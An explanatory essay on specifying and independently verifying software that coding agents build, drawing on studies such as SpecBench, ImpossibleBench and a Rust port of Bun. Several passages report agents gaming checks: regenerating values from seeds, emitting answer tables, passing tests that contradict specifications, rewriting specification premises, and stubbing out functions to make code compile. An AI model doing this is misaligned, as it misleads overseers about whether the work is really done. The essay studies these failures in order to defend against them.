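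The gain surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a short seed. The agent had noticed this, so its program kept only a 16-byte seed per key and recalculated the value when a client asked for it. The program returned correct values and passed the tests without storing any of the values clients had sent. Under the paper's sample specification, 250 million values of 100 bytes would take up 25 GB, more than the 8 GB of memory allowed, while the seeds would need only 4 GB.

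*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, divides this failure into a requirement gap and a model gap. The requirement gap was that nobody had written that the store must keep the values clients supply. The model gap was that the benchmark used predictable values, whereas real clients can send anything. The paper recommends both adding the missing requirement and testing with unpredictable values.

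A machine-checked proof would not close either gap. It would show that the program meets the written requirements in every situation that the model of the environment includes. If the model includes only the benchmark's values, the proof succeeds because the program returns the right value each time. Such a proof can close the evaluation gap as Krentsel and colleagues define it, which is any case where the checks accept a program that breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions. Sion and April define the term differently.

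One objection to their account of the requirement gap is that the sample specification already requires a read to return the last value written. If that has to hold for any 100 bytes a client might send, the trick fails, because 16 bytes can distinguish only 2¹²⁸ of the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values. A proof covering all possible values would have exposed the program, even without a requirement about storage. But somebody would first have had to put "any value" into the statement to be proved, and the researchers admit that they had not thought to require storage at all.

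A proof is less likely to expose other omissions from a specification. In *Vero* (2026), agents had to write programs and prove them correct. One task was to find the lowest-cost way to pair two sets of items. The agents avoided a fast but complicated method and tried every possible pairing instead. The result provably had the lowest cost, as the specification required. But the specification left out speed, and two sets of 20 items have about 2.4 billion billion possible pairings.

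Most gaps in a specification are less dramatic. Liu and colleagues specified an "8 GB memory budget", and the agent's store used all 8 GB before it had any work to do, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds. After they added a field for spare memory, the same agent left about 15% free. In another run, the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers, and the agent's store used each key directly as a position in memory. With most other keys, it would have returned wrong data without warning. If a deployment will have keys like those in the test data, Liu and colleagues recommend adding that to the specification, which makes the same code a legitimate optimisation.

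### Keeping the specification and regenerating the code

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, argues for relying on the specification more than on the code, though this may seem risky when omissions are so easy to make. He treats the specification as the lasting record of a program and the code as a product that agents can regenerate at any time, so reviewers should spend their effort on the specification.

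Monperrus's experiment started with a 926-word specification, written by a language model, for a simple coding agent. It covers the agent's command-line options, its handling of conversations and errors, and its cycle of calling tools. Monperrus gave Claude Code the specification and a one-line prompt, and it wrote the agent in Python. He then gave this new agent the same specification and prompt, and it wrote a second program. He reports that he checked both programs by hand and that both satisfied the specification.

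This shows that a short text can be enough to produce a working program twice, the second time using the agent generated from that text. A program counted as correct if it matched the text, so the experiment did not test whether the text described what anybody wanted, or what happens when requirements change over the years. A coding agent is also a familiar kind of program, so the models may have filled gaps in the text from their training, which they can't do for one shop's returns policy. Monperrus leaves open whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 words or more, and reports that older or smaller models fail.

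Later work has extended the idea. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, had ten programs generated from one fixed specification of access rules, each without access to the others. All ten passed the same test suite, which included 1,000 random requests and used a separately written reference program to determine the correct results. Di Santi presents this as evidence of consistency under those tests, not as proof of correctness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSFOUNDRY*, generated a whole operating system from about 8,000 lines of specification, and it passed all 70 of its functional tests.

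The choice of agent still matters. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) compares specifications written by different agents, one of about 1,597 lines and another of about 193. The longer one did not reliably lead to better programs. Gemini's results changed substantially when it rewrote a specification in its own preferred form, but the same approach didn't consistently help Copilot. A team that changes its agent therefore can't assume that its old specification will produce an equally good program.

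The two positions overlap, since Monperrus also warns that an error in the specification reaches every program generated from it. Behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as the shop's rounding, is a harder problem. A regenerated program could round refunds differently from the old one and still conform. A specification can be the lasting record of what people have decided, but they still need the old code and its test results as a record of everything else.

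Monperrus's advice on writing specifications is useful either way. He suggests keeping them under 1,500 words and describing what the program does, without naming libraries or data structures. He also suggests going through the generated code and checking whether the specification describes each behaviour. In the key–value store, this check would have led straight to the random-number generator. But somebody has to read the code to do it, and his approach is meant to reduce that work.

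### Building the program twice to find ambiguity

Authors usually can't see the ambiguity in their own sentences. To find it, Monperrus proposes giving the specification to two engineers, or two independent language models, and checking whether their programs behave the same from the outside. The two should not see each other's work or any existing code, because they may copy an interpretation of the specification instead of forming their own.

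Suppose a customer may return an item within 30 days of delivery. A parcel arrives on 1 June at 14:00, and the customer asks to return it on 1 July at 18:00. One program counts calendar days, gets 30 and accepts the return. The other counts 24-hour periods and refuses the return because the request is four hours late. Both readings are reasonable, so the owner has to choose one and the text has to change. Such differences tend to occur at a rule's limits, so the inputs should include exact limits, empty fields and repeated requests.

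*Jas* (2026), which describes five programs built from a shared specification, points out that a difference between programs may come from a flaw in the specification, in one of the programs or in both. The method does find real ambiguities, though. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) reports one in a mobile network standard, which has no rule for a message that names a connection that is no longer active. One program, OAI, responds by freeing a single connection, while another, srsRAN, disconnects the whole device, which an attacker could exploit to cut people off.

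Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence about a specification than a difference between them, because both builders can misread a sentence in the same way. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They ran 48 programs written by coding agents on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The overlap persisted across different agents and programming languages, and many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. Comparing programs can therefore miss ambiguities in the passages that are hardest to follow.

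The programs still differed often enough that when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But adding more builders of the same kind doesn't guarantee that an ambiguity in the task will show up. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model translated a programming task into formal specifications in two languages. The translations mostly agreed within each language, but the two languages led to conflicting readings of how to treat an empty word. Anyone who had used only one language would have missed the ambiguity.

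### A contract to approve before any code exists

Sion and April's proposal for making the text checkable is a document they call a Verification Contract, which sets out what somebody has to demonstrate before people accept the software. The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn each requirement into guarantees, which are claims that a single counterexample could prove false.
2. Name the evidence that each guarantee needs, such as a kind of test and how thorough it must be.
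3. List the questions that the text leaves open, without answering them by guesswork.
4. Have a person with the authority to decide approve the document before any code exists.

The contract should be written before the code, because once code exists, its builder can shape the claims to fit it. An agent other than the builder may draft the contract, but a person has to approve it. Sion and April argue that people can keep up with this work because a contract grows with the number of requirements and risks, while agents can produce far more code than anyone can read. That is plausible but untested, since in their own experiment they gave verifiers the specification directly and produced no contracts.

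Open questions are easier to answer when they list the competing interpretations. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a tool that writes such questions before it writes any code. For each doubtful phrase, it quotes the words, explains why they matter, asks a question and offers two interpretations, recommending one where there is a usual choice. One earlier version, limited to three ambiguities per run, reported 172 of a possible 180 over 60 runs. A model that nearly always reaches its limit may be padding the list, so somebody should remove the trivial questions before the owner sees them.

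The owner may take a while to answer. Until then, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to actions it can undo. At the shop, the agent could build and test against the payment provider's practice system but not charge real cards.

### Retrying a payment

If the shop's owner writes "Payments should be safe to retry," no test could show this to be false, because "safe" could mean almost anything. Sion and April give a much better example of a requirement, that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. If the shop charges a card but its reply gets lost, the customer sees an error and presses the button again, and a badly written program charges the card twice.

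Even this sentence leaves gaps. A program that never charges anybody would satisfy it perfectly. It also doesn't define a retry, and a customer who buys two identical mugs on purpose should pay twice. Programs usually solve this with an idempotency key, a label that the customer's browser attaches to a payment and sends again with each retry. ("Idempotent" means that doing something repeatedly has the same effect as doing it once.) A draft contract for the shop might look like this:

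```
REQ-23  Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction.

Guarantees
  G1  A valid payment and all its retries create exactly one transaction.
  G2  A request is a retry if it has the same customer and the same key,
      even if the customer has logged in again.
  G3  Two customers who send the same key make two separate payments.
  G4  G1 also holds for retries that reach different servers at the same time.

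To gather evidence for G1, the tester charges the card, drops the reply, and resends the request three times, then counts the transactions in the payment provider's records. For G2, the tester repeats the G1 test with a new login before each retry. For G3, the tester sends the same key from two accounts and expects two transactions. For G4, the tester sends 100 copies of the request at once to two servers, and repeats this 50 times.

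Open questions
  Is an empty key valid?
  If the bank declined the first attempt, may a retry charge the card?
  What should happen if a retry has a different amount?

Approved by: nobody yet
```

The word "exactly" in G1 rules out the program that never charges anyone. G2 settles what the key belongs to, which Sion and April also had to settle for the service they tested. In that service, the key belongs to the user, not the login session. If it belonged to the session, a customer who logged in again after an error could pay twice.

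The evidence for G1 comes from the payment provider because the shop's own database could be wrong. If the program charged the card twice but recorded only one payment, a test that counted the shop's records would still pass. Testing G4 requires more than one server, since a test on a single machine can't show what happens when two servers receive the same key before either has recorded it. Sion and April's sample report lists simultaneous retries across servers as "not verified" because their test environment doesn't cover them, so the owner knows that this risk remains.

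Each answer to the question about empty keys has a drawback. If the shop treats an empty key like any other, a customer's second purchase without a key will look like a retry of the first, and the shop won't charge for it. If it treats every request without a key as new, a retry can charge the customer twice. Refusing such requests avoids both problems but shuts out any older app that doesn't send keys. The builder could program any of these in a few minutes, but the owner has to choose. The approved contract should record the choice, who made it and the date.

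### Who may change the specification

Suppose a test of G2 fails because the program charges a customer again after a new login. The builder can fix the program or, if it has permission to edit the contract, add "within the same session" to the definition of a retry. After that edit, the program conforms to the contract and the test appears to be wrong, but the program still charges the customer twice.

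The same move works for any fault, because every program *P* satisfies some specification *S* (*P* ⊨ *S*), if only the one that requires whatever *P* already does. If the builder controls both the program and the specification, conformance is true by definition and gives no information about the program.

Some systems let agents change the specification as well as the code. In OSFOUNDRY, agents do this when a test or review exposes a mismatch between the two. This may be sensible for technical details, such as the order in which parts of an operating system must lock shared data, because the first draft can easily be wrong. Tests and feedback from developers also limit how much agents can change the specification. But a rule like the shop's 30-day rule records the shop owner's decision, so an agent that revises it makes a new decision on the owner's behalf.

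Taking away permission to edit the file doesn't fully solve the problem. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider a correct solution but choose one that breaks a requirement, for a reason they find acceptable. One agent added a premise that was not in the task description. Its program met the requirement under that premise, but under the actual description, new data could overwrite a field that it should have left alone. The program failed two of 69 tests. The agent had in effect rewritten the specification in its reasoning, and the researchers could see the difference because they had an unaltered copy.

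Freezing the specification also makes it clear that any closer match between it and the code comes from changes to the code. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent repeatedly compared a codebase of 717,000 lines with a frozen specification and corrected the code. It made 116 corrections over 17 rounds. The fourth round produced 21, more than any of the first three, so a short list of faults in one round did not mean that the work was nearly finished. The agent judged its own corrections, so the total measures how much it changed, not how many faults remained.

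A frozen specification can still change, because owners change their minds and builders find mistakes in it. The builder can read the specification and propose a change, giving the old wording, the new wording and a case where they lead to different results. Someone with authority over the requirement then accepts or rejects the proposal. After an accepted change, the affected tests need review, including those that still pass, because they may be checking the old rule.

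In a Git repository, this command shows whether anyone has changed the specification since a person approved it:

```
git diff 7c41e9a -- spec/
```

Here `7c41e9a` is the approved commit, and the command prints nothing if the folder's committed files are the same as in that commit. The owner should keep the commit number somewhere the builder can't edit. Otherwise the builder could replace it along with the text.

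## Having the work tested by someone other than its builder

A frozen specification helps only if somebody tests the program against it. In many projects, the same agent writes the code and the tests, repairs whatever fails, and reports that all the tests pass. Accepting work on evidence that its builder produced is called self-validation. Sion and April point out that standards for critical software have long required verification independent of the developers.

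A builder's passing tests can mislead in three ways:

- The builder fits the program to the tests it can see. If every test returns a single item, code that ignores the quantity will pass.
- The code and its tests share one misreading. The shop's builder counted the 30 days from the order in both, so each seemed to confirm the other.
- The builder tests only what it thought of. Its program may be entirely correct, but if a later agent breaks something untested, the tests will still pass.

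### Fitting the visible tests

Researchers detect the first problem by keeping a second set of tests hidden from the builder and calculating the evaluation gap, which is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Both sets must come from the same specification, or the gap may only reflect differences in what they test.

The studies calculate pass rates differently. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) counts the tests that a program passes, while Sion and April count the programs that pass every test. Suppose ten programs pass all the visible tests and each fails 2 of 100 hidden ones. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is 2 points by the first method and 100 by the second, so gaps from different studies may not be comparable.

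Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode built 30 systems for SpecBench, from a small parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joined two tables and another grouped rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, but it produced a table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program managing the run chose the table because it selected versions by their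 visible score.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but that seems too broad, since an agent that tried and failed to build a coherent database would produce the same gap. When they let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. So some of the gap probably reflects how hard the work is.

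Larger systems tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper gives both figures). Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard collection doesn't test for. The builder had not worked towards SpecBench's tests, so the gap came from incomplete testing rather than overfitting. The shop would have the same problem if it tested only valid refund requests.

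Asking an agent to look for such problems in its own work doesn't reliably reduce them. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to improve programs and sometimes reviewed their own progress for signs that they were exploiting the visible score. On some tasks, the visible score improved without any real gain. When agents reviewed their progress after each improvement, the share of such tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

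In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests that contradict the specification. They told agents to follow the specification when the two conflicted, so any pass meant that the agent had broken an instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in real repositories when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests also contradicted one another. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9%.

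A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's violation rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but a similar change on the larger tasks only reduced it from 66% to 54%. Adding an explicit option to stop and call for a person then lowered it to 9%, though this helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, but agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only was a compromise that stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code to fit them.

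Newer models have replaced those tested in ImpossibleBench, but *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, finds that current frontier models "retain a high propensity to cheat". The two benchmarks measure cheating differently, so comparing their rates can't show whether agents have improved since 2025.

A project can create an impossible task by accident. If the shop's owner decides that refunds should round to the nearest cent, the old test that expects 6.66 will contradict the specification. An agent that tries to make every test pass may then restore the old rounding.

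### Finding out what the tests would notice

Even honest tests can miss a lot. This invented function charges a customer's card once for each idempotency key, the label that identifies retries of the same payment:

```python
receipts = {}

def pay(customer, key, cents):
    if cents <= 0:
        return "refused"
    label = (customer, key)
    if label not in receipts:
        receipts[label] = charge_card(customer, cents)
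    return receipts[label]
```

The builder has written two tests. In one, a customer pays 500 cents and retries with the same key, and the test checks that there is only one charge. In the other, the customer tries to pay −1 cent, and the test checks that the payment is refused. Together they run every line of the function, so a line coverage tool would report 100%.

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. The tests catch a mutant if any of them fails, and otherwise it survives. A surviving mutant shows a mistake that the tests would miss.

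| Change to the function | Effect | Do the two tests catch it? | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `not in` becomes `in` | New payments crash | Yes | The existing retry test |
| `cents <= 0` becomes `cents < 0` | The shop tries to charge zero | No | A payment of 0 cents |
| `(customer, key)` becomes `key` | A second customer with the same key pays nothing | No | Two customers using one key |
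| The function charges `cents + 1` | Customers pay a cent too much | No | A check of the amount charged |
| `(customer, key)` becomes `(key, customer)` | None | No | Nothing |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, so it doesn't count. The mutation score is the share of the others that the tests catch:

mutation score = caught mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants) = 1 ÷ (5 − 1) = 25%

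A test runs that line but misses the extra cent because it counts charges without checking their amounts. Sion and April cite research that found coverage was not strongly related to how well tests found faults, after controlling for the size of the test set. They also cite work showing that tests that catch more mutants tend to catch more real faults.

A high mutation score doesn't show that the program is right. If the shop's code wrongly counts the 30 days from the order, tests written to match it can score 100%. Mutation testing can also fail to reveal missing code. The payment function never compares a retry's amount with the original amount, so there is no such comparison to alter.

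Property-based testing, which checks a general statement on many generated inputs, can cover more situations than the builder thought of. For payments, each input should be a sequence of calls. If the bank accepts every charge, one useful property is that

number of charges = number of different customer–key pairs with a positive amount

Suppose Ana pays with key `k1`, Ben pays with the same key, and Ana retries. The property requires two charges, but the mutant that ignores the customer makes only one, so the test fails.

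How well this works depends on how the program generates the inputs. If it creates a new random key for every call, it will almost never produce a retry or make two customers share a key. If it instead picks each call's customer and key uniformly at random from three customers and three keys, two calls have the same key but different customers with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The probability that 100 separate two-call sequences all miss this combination is (7/9)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 billion.

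The property would still miss the extra cent because it only counts charges. Mutation testing would reveal that omission, and the tester could add a second property that checks the amounts.

### A fresh session compared with the builder

Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier finds faults that the builder's own tests miss. A verifier is an agent, program or person that produces evidence about the builder's work; theirs was an agent. They used three small Python services with ten requirements each and added 46 seeded faults, which are deliberate errors for testing whether a check works.

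| Service | Author of the specification, hidden tests and faults | Seeded faults |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | The researchers | 14 |
| Room booking | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 17 |
| Equipment loans | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 15 |

Each fault was one small edit to a correct reference program. The edited program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests. It wrote a program and its own tests, and had up to five rounds to fix failures. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation then wrote tests from only the specification and the name of the code to test. The researchers froze these tests, then gave the verifier read-only access to the program and up to six mutants that had survived its tests. The verifier could then add tests to catch those mutants.

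When a test failed, the builder was told which guarantee the program had violated, the input and the observed behaviour, but was not shown the test code. This made it harder to fit the program to the verifier's tests. The builder could reject a complaint that contradicted the specification. The researchers ran each service five times and tried each phase alone and both together. They also tested GPT-5.5, a model from another provider, as the verifier.

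| Author of the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | Average | False oracles | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fresh session, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Fresh session, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Fresh session, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |
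| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% | 69,800 |

The first four columns of figures show the share of seeded faults that the tests detected. The main comparison is between the builder, at 85.1%, and a fresh session of the same model that completed both phases, at 95.4%.

Most faults didn't distinguish between the two. For 34 of the 46, detection was the same. The fresh session did better on 11 of the remaining 12, and the builder on one. If there were no real difference, each of these 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would have probability

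*p* = 2 × (1 + 12) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.006

This calculation, called a sign test, supports a real difference, but the evidence is concentrated in two services. On equipment loans, the builder and the fresh session detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. Without the service the researchers wrote themselves, the result was 7 faults to none (*p* = 0.016), and all seven came from room booking.

The differences mostly came from behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. In the documents and payments service, payment keys and page markers belonged to the user, not to the login session. Two seeded faults changed this. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the fresh session caught them 6 times out of 10.

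Independence may not be the only reason for the improvement. The verifier also spent many more tokens on testing and had surviving mutants to work from in the second phase. The experiment didn't give the builder the same extra budget and mutants in its own session, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra work.

Starting from the specification alone also helped verifiers identify open questions, and they raised at least one in 91.1% of runs. In all five runs on the relevant service, the fresh session that completed both phases asked whether an empty payment key was valid. Neither the builder nor the verifier that saw the code from the start asked this in any run.

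### False alarms and a fault in the test runner

A false oracle is a test that rejects correct behaviour. Genuine false oracles made up 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests. Most of these false oracles required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded.

Even a low rate can block a lot of good work, since one false oracle is enough to make a test set fail. If each of 100 tests independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is

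1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The test runner in Sion and April's experiment caused many more false alarms. Verifiers had written some tests to run several times with different arguments, but the runner called them with no arguments, so they failed on every program, including the reference. These made up 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had initially counted as invalid.

The defect didn't inflate the detection results, because the researchers excluded any test that failed on the reference program. When they later ran the affected tests properly, the fresh session did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on none. But the defect made the verifiers look much worse at deciding what to release. With the original results, the fresh session that completed both phases would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and with the corrected results it would still have done so in 8 of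 15.

One builder explained these failures in its reply, but the researchers found the defect only after the runs. A test runner should report "could not run" separately from "failed", because an error in a test is not evidence of a fault in the program. If there is no reference program, developers can ask the verifier to quote the guarantee behind each test, so a person can settle disputes.

None of the builder's programs was faulty, and all of them passed the visible and hidden tests in every run, so the study could measure how often a verifier would block good work but not how often it would stop bad work. The 95.4% figure doesn't measure this either, because it refers to small faults that other people and models put into a reference program. A fault from the builder's own misreading might be harder for the same model to notice.

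### Four kinds of independence

Sion and April adapt their idea of independence from a standard for checking human-written software. They treat context and model as parts of technical independence, and replace financial independence with an agent's incentives.

| Independence of | What it requires | How the shop could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The verifier hasn't seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests | The builder's misreading is in AGENTS.md, which the verifier loads |
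| Model | A different model does the checking | Two differently named agents run the same model |
| Management | The builder doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier | The builder starts a helper agent and tells it what to test |
| Incentive | The verifier's goal isn't tied to the builder's success | The verifier's instructions are to get the release approved |

A new session isn't enough for an independent context if it loads the project's notes. The shop could give its verifier a separate folder and a brief like this:

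```
Included:  the approved contract and the interface description
Left out:  code, builder's tests, notes, AGENTS.md, transcripts
Task:      Write tests for G1 to G4 and quote the guarantee behind each.
           List open questions without answering them.
           Report failures, but do not repair the program.
```

The last line matters because a verifier that repairs the program becomes a second builder and may start defending its own work. After the verifier finishes its first set of tests, the team can save a copy of them that neither agent can change, and then show the verifier the code.

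The experiment compared only different contexts and models. The case for independent management and incentives rests on reasoning and on experience with human developers.

### Whether different authors make different mistakes

A verifier can't reliably catch a misreading that it shares with the builder. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each misreads 5% of requirements, and a misreading goes undetected only if both make the same one. If their misreadings were independent, at most 0.25% of requirements (5% × 5%) would have an undetected misreading. But if the verifier repeats 40% of the builder's misreadings, the figure rises to 2%, at least eight times as high. The overlap can therefore matter more than the verifier's overall error rate.

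The best-known test of such overlap is the 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues later repeated with agents. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the missile-defence program. The programs were very reliable. Six passed all of a million random tests, and each of the others passed more than 99% of them.

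The programs still failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two or more failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and shared faults affected programs from both universities. For example, some programs had to test whether three points lay on a straight line, where the angle could be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

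Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to difficult parts of the problem, not to the specification. They warned that their result came from one application, and did not conclude that separately written programs were useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment, many agents also made the same geometry mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. A majority vote among three programs removed many individual mistakes but couldn't remove every shared one. The worst single program failed on 10,469 of the million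 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at many smaller tasks. They used 12 models and 224 programming problems, and compared shared failures with the number expected by chance:

expected shared failures = failures of program A × failures of program B ÷ number of tests

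If two programs fail independently, one on 10 of 100 tests and the other on 20, they should share 2 failures on average. The real programs shared far more failures than independence would predict. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. Groups built from a single model got less than 30% of the possible gain, so mixing models helped, but only partly.

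Models also share errors outside code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different providers. After accounting for accuracy, sharing a provider raised the rate of agreement on those questions by only about two percentage points. Models judging other models also approved wrong answers that matched their own, and so overrated weaker models.

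*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so the majority can outvote a model that has the right answer.

People may add more variety to the testing than another model does. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that programs written by people and programs written by models often failed on different tests, so combining the two worked well. The study compared programs, not verifiers, but it gives some reason to have a person write a few of the tests for important requirements.

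### Why one pair of models can't settle the question

In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 detected 85.1% of the seeded faults as a verifier, while the fresh Claude session detected 95.4%. Claude did better on 13 faults and worse on none. The two verifiers differed in more than their provider, so this result doesn't show that using another provider's model is a bad idea. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing these tests. GPT-5.5 may also have tested less thoroughly, since it used 69,800 tokens per run and Claude used 125,900.

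The main reason to use another provider's model is that it might correctly understand a requirement that the builder misunderstood. But this builder had understood the requirements, and the seeded faults came from the researchers and two other models, so the comparison mostly measured the two verifiers' skill at testing.

A better experiment would use faulty programs from builders of both providers and have both models verify each program with equal budgets:

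| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One verifier finds more faults in both builders' programs | It is better at testing |
| Each verifier finds more faults in the other provider's programs | A different provider helps |
| Each verifier finds more faults in its own provider's programs | Familiarity with the builder's style may help |

Even that would describe only two models. Researchers would need several models of similar ability from each provider to draw a conclusion about providers in general. On current evidence, a team has better reasons to keep the builder's notes and tests away from the verifier, and to choose a model that tests well, than to insist on a different provider.

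## Checking against sources that no agent in the project wrote

A verifier in a fresh session reads the same specification as the builder and may misread it in the same way. Some evidence doesn't depend on how any agent read the task, such as the behaviour of an older program or a recording of the software running. A proof checker applies fixed rules regardless of what the builder believed. Each of these sources can settle only some questions, and agents can still spoil the evidence from any of them.

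### An existing program and its tests

When a team replaces a working program, the old program and its tests show much of what the new one must do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a replacement. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and its developers had written it in Zig. Programmers using Zig must release memory themselves at the right moment, and mistakes in this had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, so Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines (not counting comments) into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the port took 11 days in May 2026. The model use before the merge cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

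The team used Bun's existing test suite to judge whether the port was good enough. The tests are in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so the team could use them on the port without translating them. On Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 comparisons in 60,624 tests. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. He checked that the tests were running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Because the suite existed before the port, the agents' reading of the Zig code couldn't have influenced the tests.

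The old Zig code was a second reference. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner also compared many of the Zig and Rust files himself. The compiler was a much weaker check, because empty functions also compile. When Sumner asked for all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins.

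By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, which are things that worked before a change and stopped working after it. The team has fixed them all. Sumner attributes most of them to code that looks the same in both languages but does something different. Here is one pair, simplified:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == index);           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);   // Rust
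```

Zig always runs the function inside the brackets. Rust leaves the whole second line out of release builds, the versions that users get, so the file never went onto a list that Bun needs for reloading web pages during development. Everything worked in debug builds, which means that testing only those would never have revealed the fault. Three other regressions show how particular the triggers can be:

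| Situation | Old Bun | Port |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the UTF-16 format with one byte left over | Ignored the byte | Crashed |
| A project with more than 270,272 long file names to store | Worked, up to 8.4 million | Crashed |
| A list of updates that includes the package `oxfmt` | Printed `oxfmt` | Printed `oxfmtr` |

The second of these came from a temporary value. The original code used 2,048, while the port used 64, with a comment marking it as a stand-in until a later phase. Evidently, no one replaced it. A search for comments containing words such as "until" or "placeholder" would be easy to add to the checks on any port.

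Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of automated security review and has set up fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails. After 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests. People review these before merging them.

The old program could be wrong as well. The port fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version. One existing test expected an error when a file contained 25,000 levels of nested data. The port needs less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. The test was a false oracle because it treated a limit of the old program as a requirement.

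Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and his count covers only the regressions that somebody noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that the port is in use by searching the program file of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and finding the names of 563 Rust source files. This doesn't show that the code is correct, although wide use gives hidden faults more chances to appear.

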